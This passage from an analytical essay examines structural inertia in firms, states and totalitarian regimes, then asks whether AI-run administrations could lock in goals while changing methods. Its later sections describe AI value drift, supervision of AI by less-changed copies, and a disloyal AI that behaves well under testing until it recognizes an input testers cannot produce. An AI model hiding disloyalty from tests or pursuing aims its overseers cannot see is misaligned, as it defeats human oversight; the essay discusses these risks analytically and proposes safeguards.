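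The interfaces are much harder to change, because every unit has arranged its work around them. If readers start to expect news every hour, the newspaper has to give up the nightly file, and both editors and printers have to reorganize. A modular structure therefore makes some changes easy and leaves others as hard as ever, and its designers have to guess in advance which changes will matter. Units that seldom consult one another may also miss improvements that require them to change together.

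Benner and Tushman add that modular products and cheap communication have moved much innovation out of firms and into communities of outside contributors. A firm can then draw on more ideas than its own staff could produce. They think it is unclear how a firm should organize to innovate both internally and with outsiders, and they suggest that existing theories, including their own, may no longer fit.

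### Routines that change as people use them

All these proposals treat routines as a source of stability that an organization has to work around. The organization scholar Martha Feldman began with the same view. She spent about 1,750 hours over four years with the housing department of a large state university to learn why routines stay the same. She chose five routines that recur every year, such as hiring staff and closing the halls for the summer, because she expected them to be especially resistant to change. Most of them changed substantially during her study, as she reports in *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change* (Feldman, 2000).

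On move-in weekend, for example, 10,000 students used to arrive over three days and cause huge traffic jams. An administrator persuaded the city police to make the streets outside the halls one-way, and the department gave each car 30 minutes to unload. Once that worked, the staff turned to a smaller problem, the carpet sellers who blocked the entrances. People made these changes without a crisis to prompt them, after seeing what had gone wrong the previous year or what had become possible.

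The department also began to screen applicants for its roughly 350 student jobs centrally, instead of leaving this to each hall. The recruits became more uniform, and central administrators used the opportunity to train them as specialists in problems such as eating disorders. Many hall directors objected because they wanted mixed teams that resembled their residents.

Most of these changes were peripheral in Hannan and Freeman's sense, because the department still housed students and just did it better. The hiring reform is less clear, because it moved some authority from the halls to the centre and changed whom the student staff turned to for help. A series of modest improvements might therefore change an organization's core without anyone planning it.

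Feldman and Pentland developed a general theory from this idea in *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change*. They distinguish the abstract pattern of a routine from the particular occasions when people carry it out. Those occasions differ, and a variation that works may become part of the pattern, but it may also leave the pattern unchanged. *The Persistence of Flexible Organizational Routines* (2005), a study of a high-tech manufacturer, found that staff could use a routine flexibly for years without altering it. The surrounding organization limited lasting change, and only some people had the power to bring it about.

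Slow routines may even help an organization to adapt. *Inertia in Routines* (Yi, Knudsen and Becker, 2016) shows this in a theoretical model of an organization with many interdependent routines. If some routines take longer to change than others, changes can take effect in a different order from the one managers chose. Suppose a shop decides to raise its prices and then retrain its staff, but new prices take months to introduce. Customers get the better service first and may accept the higher prices more readily. Because of the delay, the shop has tried a sequence that nobody planned. That sequence could just as easily have been a bad one, and the model doesn't show how often real organizations benefit.

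### Organizations that improvise in emergencies

Some organizations have to be extremely reliable in conditions they cannot fully predict. From the 1980s, Karlene Roberts and her colleagues studied what they called high-reliability organizations, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power, where serious accidents were much rarer than the danger of the work would suggest. On a carrier, rank normally determines who decides, but while the flight deck is busy, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem. During those periods, even a junior sailor who sees danger can stop a landing, and the normal hierarchy returns afterwards.

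The psychologist Karl Weick, who worked with Roberts, argued that such organizations are reliable because people vary what they do. Wind, waves and equipment are never exactly the same, so a crew that always acted identically would get different results. This is a good objection to the 1984 theory, because low variance in performance doesn't require people to act the same way every time.

But the crew's flexibility depends on fixed roles and rules for who may take over, which everyone knows, and on constant rehearsal. In this respect a carrier is much like the army that switches between routines, and it needs a similar amount of training.

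Weick also analysed a case in which improvisation failed. In 1949, a forest fire at Mann Gulch in Montana overtook a crew of firefighters who had parachuted in. Their foreman burned a patch of grass and told the others to join him in the ashes. They had never seen this done, and nobody joined him. The foreman survived, but 13 men died. Weick thought the crew had already stopped working as a group, so the men had little reason to trust a strange order.

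Researchers picked the high-reliability organizations because they had few accidents, so the studies can't show how many others improvised in the same way and failed. The emergencies were also brief and didn't change the organization's goals. An aircraft carrier's crew can cope with a damaged plane, but that skill would be little help if the navy no longer needed carriers.

It seems fairly clear that organizations can widen the range of conditions they handle if they pay for training, spare capacity or duplicate units. The evidence that they can change their core features in these ways is much weaker. Separate units probably come closest to allowing this, because a firm whose new business outgrows its old one ends up with a different technology and strategy. But the two meta-analyses covered balance and performance, not whether firms with separate units were more likely to survive such a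 change.

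## Does the argument carry over from firms to states and regimes?

Most of the organizations in these studies depend on people who can leave. Customers can switch suppliers, donors can stop giving, and staff can resign. A state taxes its people whether or not they are satisfied, and some states don't let them leave. Several of the 1984 paper's assumptions therefore seem less likely to hold for states.

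### What is different about a state

Assumption 1 is that selection favours reliable and accountable organizations, because clients and investors avoid the others. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), observes that communist rule was very secure when Stalin and Mao were starving millions to death. The public clearly wasn't selecting for good service, but a ruler still needs tax revenue and obedient soldiers. Assumption 1 therefore holds in a narrower form, in which selection favours regimes that reliably raise revenue and suppress opponents. Assumption 2 also holds, since a tax office needs stable roles and routines as much as a factory does.

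Coercion also makes reorganizing less likely to end a regime. In the Great Leap Forward, Mao forced a drastic reorganization on Chinese farming and industry, and about 30 million people starved. It's hard to imagine a firm surviving a reorganization that went so badly, but the Communist Party stayed in power. Reorganizing did make the system less reliable, as Hannan and Freeman assumed, but the people who suffered couldn't switch to a competitor as a firm's customers can.

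Officials in a dictatorship must document their actions for the ruler, and even a false story can count as accountability. Caplan points out that people in totalitarian regimes are afraid to pass on bad news, because a warning sounds like dissent. A ruler can therefore have full records and know very little. In the cascade model, such opacity makes leaders too eager to reorganize. It could also produce the increasingly unreliable totalitarian bureaucracy that Péli and colleagues had to exclude from their repaired theory.

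Assumption 3, that reproducible structures resist change, probably holds for any state with human officials, because people get attached to their departments. Unlike a chief executive, a ruler can imprison officials who object, but their replacements still have to learn the new routines.

A government can also ban its competitors. In the 1977 model, a better form of organization grows alongside a worse one and takes its resources. A ruling party can prevent this at home by outlawing other parties. It then still faces rivals inside the ruling group, rebels and foreign states. The regime still counts as inert if it reorganizes more slowly than its surroundings change, but how much its slowness harms it depends on how strong those remaining rivals are.

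Finally, there are few states, and new ones rarely form. Suppose rigid regimes have a 1% chance of ending each year and flexible ones have a 2% chance. With 500 of each, the rigid ones will almost certainly have more survivors after 20 years. With five of each, there is about a 42% chance that the flexible ones will have at least as many. Selection among a handful of regimes is mostly luck, even if one type is twice as likely to end each year. The scarcity of new states does fit a later theorem that median inertia rises in a closed population, but the median of a handful of regimes also depends heavily on luck.

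### Do states become more fragile with age?

Premodern history offers a larger sample. In 2023 Marten Scheffer, Egbert van Nes, Luke Kemp and Chi Xu published a survival analysis of states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800. Bangladesh Post's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), a reprint of a BBC article by the researchers, describes the two databases they used, of 324 and 291 states. In both, a state's risk of ending rose over its first two centuries and then stayed high. The pattern remained when the researchers left out dynasties, which often break up over succession.

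The risk that a state will end levels off as it ages, so a few states last far longer than the rest. *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023) contrasts this with human ageing, in which the risk of dying doubles every six or seven years after infancy. However, an earlier study by Arbesman found a constant risk among 42 empires, according to *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024).

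Hannan and Freeman's Theorem 3 predicts that death rates fall with age, but here they rise. Hidden differences in frailty can't explain the rise, because they make the observed rate fall with age. They might explain why the rate levels off.

Missing data could explain some of the rise, though. Suppose every state has a 0.5% chance of ending each year, whatever its age, so that about 22% end in any 50-year period. If historians overlook half of those that last less than 50 years, only about 12% of the recorded states will end in their first 50 years, and 22% of the remainder in every 50 years after that. The risk would seem to rise and then level off, even though the actual risk never changed. The larger database adds to this concern because Kemp counted a polity as a state only if its institutions could work without relying on the ruler's charisma. That rule would tend to exclude kingdoms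 that fell apart when their founder died. Still, missing data could produce a rise lasting two centuries only if the databases left out many states that survived for a hundred years or more.

It's also unclear what counts as the end of a state. Kemp took the dates from common expert opinion, and the experts don't share a definition. An end may be a full collapse, a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another, or a fundamental political change, such as Rome's move from republic to empire. Tim Lenton, another researcher quoted in *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis*, says that some societies lived much longer but "had to reinvent themselves". If so, changing their core saved them, but a database that records a reinvention as the end of one state and the start of another can't show this.

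The researchers suggest several reasons why states might weaken with age:

- damage to the soil and forests they depend on
- growing inequality, and institutions that let an elite extract wealth
- conflict within the elite
- disease in crowded cities
- growing complexity

They did not test which of these matter. Complexity comes closest to structural inertia theory because it prolongs any reorganization. An entrenched elite might well block reform. Soil erosion and disease have little to do with rigidity. In an interview on NZCity, Kemp calls inequality the "master variable" behind collapse. Noema's *Humanity's Endgame* describes his argument that autocracy and social complexity make a state look strong while hiding its weaknesses.

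There is some direct evidence of declining resilience. Bangladesh Post reports that, before they collapsed, the first farmers of Europe and the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest took longer to recover from shocks such as droughts. A society might recover slowly because it can't reorganize, but it might also have run out of good land.

Size doesn't seem to protect states as Hannan and Freeman assumed it protects organizations. NZCity gives an average lifespan of only 155 years for empires larger than a million square kilometres. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, a simulation of Old World states, suggests a reason. About 30% of the simulated states collapse from within, and growing rivals annex the rest. The largest empires have few neighbours able to invade them, but all eventually collapse from within. Internal collapse happens in the model because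 the population outgrows the number of elite positions, so the simulation produces limited lifespans without assuming that states become rigid.

Modern states don't follow one pattern either. *Cliophysics* found that in some African countries the risk of regime change was high at first, then flat, then rising again, while other countries showed different patterns. *The Age of the State and Sociopolitical Destabilization* cites Francis Fukuyama's work on nation-building for the view that long-established states are better at reform than new ones. His examples are Germany and Japan after 1945, which the United States helped rebuild far more successfully than it created new states. This goes against the idea that inertia rises with age, although defeat and occupation had already removed much of the resistance to change there.

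### Do public agencies die?

In 1976 Herbert Kaufman compared the US government agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. Of the 421 agencies on his lists, only 27 had ended. Those 27 were about 15% of the agencies that existed in 1923, which works out to roughly 0.3% a year. This low rate supported a common belief that agencies live forever.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, showed that the sample was biased towards durable agencies. An agency founded in 1930 and closed in 1950 would appear on neither list. Lewis instead followed 426 agencies created from 1946 onwards, and 251 of them had ended by the close of 1997. (He prints this as 62%, but *Bureaucratic Deaths* in The Wilson Quarterly correctly gives 59%.) His data cover 6,550 agency-years (one agency in one calendar year), so the death rate was about 3.8% a year. At that rate, half the agencies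 would be gone in 18 years, compared with about ten years for listed companies.

Kaufman's and Lewis's findings differ partly because they define an agency's death differently. Libgober (2020) asks whether an agency has died if its former staff do the same work under a new legal body. Kaufman tended to treat such agencies as continuing. Lewis counted an agency as dead if it no longer had its original name, location and functions, even if some of its staff and work continued elsewhere. For example, when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, it created the Surface Transportation Board to take over the commission's remaining functions.

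Both can be right, because the government seldom gives up a task but often replaces the agency that performs it. It can therefore adapt even if its agencies are rigid.

Agencies die mainly for political reasons. Lewis found that agencies' death rate was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began. It was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, and about two and a half times as high in wartime. Agencies created by law were about half as likely to die as those created by executive order. Performance may matter much less. In Britain between 1989 and 2012, agencies that did worse against their targets were no more likely to be closed.

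This fits Assumption 1 poorly, because an agency can work reliably and still lose its patrons. An election can also change the environment of an agency whose goals belong to the losing party. If the agency is then shut down, rigidity is the cause only if adopting new goals could have saved it, and Lewis's data don't include attempts to do so. A one-party state has no such elections, so its agencies probably face less of this danger, except from purges and wars.

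*Political Learning from Rare Events* instead models politicians as closing an agency only after learning whether it is worth keeping, so the risk of closure doesn't simply fall as the agency gets older. If closing an agency is expensive, agencies should also be safest when the deficit is high. Hannan and Freeman, by contrast, expected scrutiny to become more dangerous when money is short.

### What ended totalitarian regimes?

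A government agency can die without harming the regime above it. Regimes that combined an official ideology, a single party and police terror are a closer comparison for a government designed to last, and several of them ended within living memory. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, written for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Stephen Clare attributes their ends to external competition, internal resistance and failed succession.

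Four of the regimes Caplan lists lost wars: Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. Caplan thinks Hitler could have remained dictator for life with a less aggressive foreign policy. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals wanted more caution. His decision to declare war on the United States was disastrous, but he made it quickly, which is nearly the opposite of structural inertia. The Nazis ruled for twelve years and the Khmer Rouge for four, so neither had long to grow rigid.

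Frightened subordinates kept bad news from the leaders of these regimes, which may well have contributed to their defeats. One could call this a different kind of rigidity, but it is a failure to learn that change is needed. It gives little evidence of how fast the regime could have changed if its leader had known.

Clare gives no example of a regime that fell to internal resistance alone. His example of failed succession is the Soviet Union, and Caplan adds Maoist China. After Mao died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping won a brief power struggle, largely returned farming to private hands and moved towards a market economy. Totalitarian rule ended, but the Communist Party kept power. This counts as a death if the unit of study is the totalitarian system, but as a successful change of economic strategy if it is the state.

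Failed succession does not fit well with a theory about rigidity, because a regime that cannot ensure that its next leader shares the last one's goals has too little reproducibility, at least at the top. Mao's system ended this way, through value drift, the unintended change of a regime's goals over time. Of the other five regimes, four lost wars that had no obvious connection with slow reorganization, so the Soviet Union is the only plausible case of a regime that ended because it was too rigid.

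Caplan describes how rigidity could bring down such a regime. Contact with richer and freer countries makes its future leaders lose faith in the system. Cutting off contact protects their faith, but then the regime can't borrow ideas and falls behind, until its neighbours can remove it at little risk to themselves. Isolated regimes have not yet clearly fallen this way, and North Korea's ruling family had been in power for 76 years when Clare wrote.

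### The Soviet Union, 1985 to 1991

Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, kept the basic structure of the state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. Other leaders later removed Khrushchev and suppressed discussion of the Party's past. As these leaders grew old, reliable veterans of the Stalin years became harder to find, and in 1985 the Party chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54, as its leader.

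Gorbachev began with limited measures, then changed the core. He loosened censorship, and from 1988 state firms had more say over what they produced. In 1989 voters could choose between candidates for a new national legislature. That year the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell. In 1990 the Party gave up its constitutional monopoly on power. A coup by hard-liners failed in August 1991, and by the end of the year the Soviet Union had dissolved.

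One reading is that the Soviet Union collapsed because it was too rigid. Central planning worked well for goals that the state could reach by brute force, and Caplan notes how fast Stalin acquired nuclear weapons. It was much worse at learning and at raising living standards. Other countries pulled ahead, and senior officials who travelled could see the difference, but for decades the leadership made few fundamental changes. On this view, the environment had shifted long before 1985, and Gorbachev's reforms affected only when and how the regime collapsed.

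The other reading is that the attempt to change destroyed the Soviet regime, as Theorem 4 would suggest. The reforms look much like a cascade. Freer newspapers exposed old crimes, which damaged the Party's authority. Elections gave the leaders of the Soviet republics authority that didn't depend on Moscow, and they used it to defy Moscow. Gorbachev surely foresaw little of this. Caplan leans toward this reading, pointing out that conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. He thinks the Party could have avoided the collapse by considering only hard-line candidates for its leadership.

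Yet Caplan also thinks that comparison with the outside world had eroded officials' faith in their system, which helps explain why there was a reformer to choose. The two readings may therefore describe successive stages, with long rigidity leading to a dangerous reform. Structural inertia theory fits either reading, so the Soviet collapse is weak evidence for it.

The disagreement is largely about what would have happened without the reforms. If an unreformed Soviet Union had a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it had a 17% chance of collapsing within six years, and the reforms were probably decisive. At 25% a year, the six-year chance was 82%, and the reforms made much less difference. Nobody can observe the yearly chance, but some evidence would help estimate it.

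Records of everyday obedience would help most. If they show that factories were missing more deliveries, more conscripts were failing to report and local officials were ignoring more orders in the years before 1985, the state was already failing. If these problems began only after the reforms, and appeared first in the regions or ministries that reformed first, the reforms are the likelier cause. Minutes of the leadership's meetings could show whether its members in 1985 feared a collapse or merely wanted faster growth.

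Comparison with similar regimes is of limited use. East Germany and Romania resisted reform and fell anyway, which seems to favour the first reading. But Moscow had stopped supporting its allies by then, and Caplan treats the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as essentially one data point. North Korea favours the second reading, since it has kept its system despite great poverty.

China's leaders changed the economic system but kept the form of authority, while Soviet leaders changed both at once. That difference might explain why Deng survived, but the main reason may be that he had an easier thing to change. China in 1976 was still largely a country of farmers, and its farming had low intricacy, in the cascade model's terms. Giving a family its own land to work is much simpler than reorganizing a steel industry whose suppliers and customers all follow the same plan.

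## Would AI let a regime be both reliable and easy to reorganize?

Deng and Gorbachev both had to reorganize states whose officials had careers to protect and had spent years learning the old system. If AI systems did the officials' work, some sources of inertia would weaken but others would remain. The table covers the sources that Hannan and Freeman named, along with intricacy and opacity from the cascade model.

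| Source of inertia | If AI does the work |
|---|---|
| Money sunk in plant and equipment | Remains. Power stations, data centres and weapons still take years to build. |
| Slow training of staff | Mostly disappears, because the regime can copy a trained system. |
| Leaders' poor knowledge of their own units | Weaker, because AI systems can record everything they do. |
| Coalitions that defend budgets and careers | Weaker, unless the AI systems pursue the interests of their own units. |
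| Precedent and moral attachment | Weaker among staff, but unchanged among citizens and rulers. |
| Legal and fiscal barriers | Remain, although a regime can rewrite its own laws. |
| Cost of information about the environment | Lower, but people still hide their opinions from a regime that punishes them. |
| Need for public acceptance | Weaker if the regime no longer needs people's work or obedience. |
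| Rivals that copy any good response | Remains, and rivals may copy faster. |
| Intricacy | Remains. |
| Opacity | Could fall or rise. |

AI would mainly weaken three of the processes that Hannan and colleagues think delay change: politics, slow learning and moral attachment. It would do less to reduce delays caused by an organization's structure, because a change in one unit can force a change in another whether people or AI systems do the work.

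The entry on coalitions is one of the least certain. Even without a pension to protect, an AI system that runs a ministry and was trained to make it succeed might oppose a merger for much the same reasons as a minister would.

AI's effect on opacity is also hard to predict. Before a merger, an AI system could check every forgotten rule, such as the hospital's rule about night doctors. But if human rulers can't follow how their AI systems reach decisions, they may foresee even less of what a reorganization will do.

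### Copying a whole administration

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel optimistically imagines a company in which AI systems do all the work, including the management. He thinks that however clever these workers were, the company's main advantage would be that it could copy them. It could copy one excellent engineer, or a whole team that had worked well together. Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of a single AI executive, which could then absorb what all the copies had learned.

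Suppose a government has to train 10,000 tax officials for three months each to apply a new tax code. That takes 2,500 person-years. An AI administration could train one system and copy it 10,000 times. The administration would be highly reproducible because every office would run the same system. It would also be quick to change because a new version could reach every office at once. Assumption 3 of the 1984 theory, that reproducible structures resist change, rules out this combination.

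Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why the best corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answers that corporations consist of people, whom nobody can copy. A corporation may fail to replicate itself from one year to the next, which Branwen thinks is why corporations age. On this view, firms become rigid partly because they can't reproduce what once made them good, so copying would help them preserve those strengths and become less rigid.

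Copying could also make it cheaper to keep routines in reserve. Unlike soldiers, a stored AI system doesn't forget what it doesn't practise, so a regime could keep a complete wartime administration for little more than the price of storage, though it would have to update that administration as the country changed. The regime could also run the old system alongside a new one until the new one proved reliable, and return to the old system if the new one failed. Human organizations can seldom do this, because their staff have moved on and forgotten the old routines.

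Patel says he is only 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work. He argues that employees would no longer pursue aims that differ from the firm's. But he adds in a footnote that conflicting aims would become a worse problem between the AI executives, who would know everything about the firm, and the shareholders, who would know almost nothing. A ruler would be in much the same position as the shareholders. If the administration proposed to reorganize itself, the ruler might have no independent way to judge the plan.

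### Keeping the goals while changing the methods

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AI could let a regime keep the same goals for millions of years, even while it learned new methods. The paper assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a particular human.

Part of their argument is about storage. A computer can compare several copies of the same data and keep the version that appears in most of them. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of an error at a given place, and errors in different copies are independent. With three copies, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and with five, about once in 100,000. A fire could destroy all the copies in one building, so the regime would also need copies in distant places. More efficient error-correcting codes exist, and a similar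 method can correct errors during computation.

A regime could store much more than a written constitution in this way. Nobody can ask the drafters of an old constitution what they would have thought of a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a regime store its goals as a mind, either an AI system or a digital copy of a human brain, that has discussed many difficult cases with the founders. When an unclear case came up, the regime could start a fresh copy of this mind and ask it to judge.

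They argue that this would also remove some of the usual reasons regimes end. AI systems don't age, so the regime wouldn't need to find successors who shared its founders' goals. A coup usually needs support, or at least tolerance, from soldiers and security services, and AI systems that shared the regime's goals would give neither.

### Safeguards that slow change down

Error correction protects stored data, but learning can still change the goals of an AI system that works correctly. To govern well, the system has to learn new facts and ways of working. If designers could keep its goals in a separate component, such as an explicit formula for what counts as a good outcome, learning could leave them unchanged. But human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and an AI system's goals might be too. Learning how to run a new tax system could then shift its goals slightly.

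Finnveden and colleagues propose several safeguards against such value drift, most of which would slow the regime down. The regime could often reset its AI systems to an earlier, well-tested state, but it would have to reteach them whatever they had learned since or lose it. It could also retest each system after it learned something new, but no office could use the new skill until the tests were over.

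Another safeguard is to have systems that have learned less supervise systems that have learned a lot. For example, an AI researcher might work on a problem for a long time but need approval for every new idea or design from copies that had spent much less time on it. The supervisors would be the systems that had changed least, somewhat like the long-serving staff who may make older firms rigid. They might reject a dangerous idea, but they might also reject a good one because it was unfamiliar.

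A regime could also ask several copies with slightly different backgrounds to vote on a decision. Voting helps if the copies drift at random, but not if they all read the same persuasive argument and drift in the same direction. If some argument kept producing changes that the supervisors distrusted, or disagreements that the copies couldn't resolve, a cautious institution could forbid its systems to consider that argument. It might even give up some kinds of research.

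These safeguards bring back something like Assumption 3, but for a different reason. People resist change because they are attached to existing arrangements and learn slowly, whereas a regime run by AI might resist it because its designers made the system hard to retrain so that it would also be hard to retrain badly.

Much depends on whether designers can separate goals from methods. If they can, the regime could closely guard the small component that holds the goals and let everything else change quickly. Otherwise, any substantial change of method might alter the goals, so the regime would have to test every such change. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. They are less sure of this than of their claims about storage, because they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

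### Can a rich regime afford the delay?

Finnveden and colleagues answer that a society with AGI might be so rich that safeguards of this kind would cost it relatively little. They suggest starting with cheap tests and using expensive ones only when there is reason for suspicion. By their figures for surveillance, renting computing power probably similar to or greater than that of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, one AI watcher for each person, day and night, would cost about $88,000 per person per year. The price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the same watcher would cost about $300 to $15,000 a year a decade later.

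Giving every AI official an AI supervisor of the same size would at most double the government's computing bill. In many cases the government could also spend money to save time, because a thousand one-hour tests take only an hour on a thousand machines.

Some delays would be harder to shorten by spending more money. If a test has to follow how a system's goals develop over a long series of experiences, each step has to wait for the one before. Tests also can't cover everything. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a disloyal system might behave well until it saw something that testers couldn't produce but it could recognize, such as the factors of a very large number. They suggest supervising a system whenever it meets such an input, and using tools that read its internal computations. Money also doesn't help if the regime needs an idea that it has forbidden its systems to consider.

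Inertia also depends on how fast the environment changes, and Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to greatly speed up technological and political change. Suppose a human ministry needs two years to reorganize and its environment shifts every ten years. An AI ministry might need only two months, but if its environment shifted every month, it would be more inert than the human one.

When they argue that an institution could use slow, inefficient safeguards, they also assume that it already dominates the world and so could stop anyone else from running less careful and more capable AI. A regime with strong rivals would have to decide how much speed to give up for safeguards.

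### Faster units, but more of them

Interdependence could also use up the speed that AI provides. In the cascade model, if n units are ranked and each one constrains every unit below it, a change at the top forces an average of

(1 + p)^(n − 1) − 1

further changes.

Suppose the chance p that a change carries over is 0.3. A human ministry has 5 units, and each takes 60 days to adjust. A change at the top forces about 1.9 further changes, which take about 111 unit-days. An AI ministry has 20 units, and each takes one day to adjust. A change at the top forces about 145 further changes, which take about 145 unit-days. The AI ministry spends more total time reorganizing, even though each of its units adjusts 60 times as fast. If each adjustment also needed four days of safety tests, the AI ministry's total would rise to about 726 unit-days.

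These numbers are only an illustration, and a regime run by AI needn't have more units than a human one. It might, though, if Patel is right that AI workers will be copies that each have deep knowledge of one kind of work. Easy and accurate communication could also lead designers to connect units that human organizations would keep separate.

Designers could avoid much of the problem by having each unit wait for those above it to settle and then adjust only once. The AI ministry would then need at most 19 days, and the human ministry about 95 on average. Working in parallel would also save calendar time.

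A modular structure would help too. If the 20 units formed four separate groups of five, a change at the top of one group would force only about 1.9 changes, or two days' work. Hannan and colleagues suggest that loosely coupled organizations have a lower p. If p fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the fully ranked ministry would face about 5 forced changes. AI can make reorganizing much faster, but a badly designed administration could lose most of that advantage. Physical work also limits the speed, since a reorganization that requires a new port will take at least as long as building the port.

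### Would the regime know when to change?

A regime that can reorganize quickly still has to notice when it should. Patel concedes that even a very capable firm can't rely on internal planning alone, because it needs some outside measure of success. Firms have profits and losses, but governments have no measure as direct, and a dictatorship suppresses some of the substitutes, such as free elections and a free press.

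Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI could make this worse for autocrats. They warn that it can undermine autocratic regimes by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*). Any government can end up with biased AI systems, but they argue that people in a democracy can see the bias and protest, while in an autocracy it is likely to stay hidden from those at the top.

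Suppose officials label complaints about food shortages as hostile rumours. An AI system that learns from these labels will filter out such complaints, so the ruler will see almost none when the next shortage begins. The ruler may then conclude that the policy is working and punish the few who still object, which leaves even fewer honest complaints for the system to learn from.

There is some evidence that better software doesn't solve this problem. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) describes a test in which Eddie Yang applied a Chinese social media company's model for detecting politically sensitive material to 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. Yang concluded that machine learning doesn't let a government see what the public wants while still suppressing dissent. A more capable system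 might learn more from what people buy or where they move, but it would still have trouble learning what people think if they carefully hid it out of fear.

Even with good data, a regime has to choose how readily its software should flag people as threats. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, calls this a calibration dilemma. Suppose 1,000 of a country's 10 million adults are plotting against the government. A system that flags people readily might catch 900 plotters but also flag 100,000 innocent people, whose families and friends may then turn against the regime. A system that flags fewer people might include only 1,000 innocent people but miss 700 plotters. The article argues that rulers swing between the two, tightening control and then abruptly loosening it, citing China as an example. A regime that does this isn't reliable in Hannan and Freeman's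 sense, because its performance varies so much.

Authoritarian governments already use secret opinion polls and petition systems to learn what their subjects think, and AI could make these cheaper to run. AI officials might also report bad news that frightened human officials would hide, unless the ruler trained them to please. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* argues that AI strengthens autocrats by weakening civil society. If so, even a badly informed regime might be secure, because its subjects would find it harder to organize.

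Finnveden and colleagues would go further. In their scenario, a dominant regime whose essential work is all done by loyal AI would have little need to know what the public thinks, because the public couldn't threaten it. This reply is strong on revolts but weaker on environmental shifts, because the regime could still misjudge a foreign rival, or a failing harvest if it cared about feeding people.

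### People and copies that stop looking for alternatives

Someone also has to think of alternatives to the present arrangement. Battu (2026), in *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression*, models how AI might affect a person's ability to do this. Let B, between 0 and 1, be the range of approaches the person has found alone, and let C be how closely their thinking has settled around the AI's suggestion. A is 1 while the AI supplies a solution and 0 while the person works alone. Then

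dB/dt = ρ(1 − A)(1 − B)

dC/dt = αA(1 − B) − δC

The person finds new approaches only while working alone, at a rate set by ρ. Help from the AI narrows their thinking at a rate set by α, most strongly when they have few ideas of their own. The narrowing fades at rate δ.

Battu compares a person who gets help first and then works alone with one who does the reverse for the same lengths of time. Both end up with the same B, but the person who got help first has a higher C whenever ρ, the rate at which people find new approaches, is greater than δ, the rate at which the narrowing fades. If δ is greater, the order reverses. For example, if ρ is 2 per month, δ is 0.5 per month and each phase lasts a month, C is about 4.5 times as high for the person who got help first. At that δ, the effect that remains after the help stops halves about every six weeks.

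Nobody has tested the model, though Battu proposes an experiment. The model describes individual learners, so it applies to a regime only to the extent that people still make or check its plans. If the model is right, a ruler's advisers should draft their own options before they see the AI's plan. Battu adds that quick agreement on one approach may be desirable in an emergency, and that an AI system that offers competing explanations can widen a person's search.

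*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) raises a related worry about organizations that replace their staff with AI. Output stays high, so managers think they have also replaced the staff's abilities. But the organization loses the people who know why its systems work as they do, and it stops training new ones. It may discover the loss only when something breaks. The paper is conceptual, and much of its evidence comes from coding tools of 2025 or earlier, which are now badly out of date. The argument is weaker if AI systems can diagnose and repair unfamiliar failures, but it still applies to a regime that expects people to take over when its AI fails.

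Copying could cause a similar problem among the AI systems. If an administration constantly merged and copied them, they might agree too soon, like the members of organizations in March's simulation who adopted the official beliefs quickly. The administration could avoid this by giving some copies different information and letting them develop separately. But its safeguards against value drift would then have to distinguish useful disagreement from early disloyalty, and a cautious regime would probably reset copies that showed either.

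## What do present AI systems and agent teams show?

No AI has yet run a government, so there is no record of how such a regime copes with changes in its environment. The nearest evidence comes from teams of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a file store or a web browser. AI companies' experience of retraining and replacing their models is also useful evidence.

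This evidence is thin, because most tests of AI set tasks that one system can do alone. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who must work out, after a merger, when a group of employees officially began their service. The calculation may be trivial, but the task is hard because the facts are scattered across a handbook, the merger agreement and several people, and they may conflict. Barres and colleagues examined 522 prominent benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, and found that only 118 (23%) claim to cover any such feature of organizational work.

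### Rules that outlast the members

Two agent team designs from 2026 store the team's routines outside the individual agents, whereas human organizations keep many of their routines in the memories of long-serving staff.

*Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026) proposes an organization with no permanent employees. Software assembles a team for each task, gives it temporary access to what it needs, and dissolves it afterwards. The records, the rules for who may alter them, and a fixed division of powers persist. Agents that do the work cannot approve it. Reviewers can approve or reject it, but see a case only when the software opens it to them. Supervisors can inspect nearly everything and halt a task, but cannot change the work. In Hannan and Freeman's terms, Zhu would fix the form of authority and let most other things vary, which is close to what the founders of a lasting regime would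 want.

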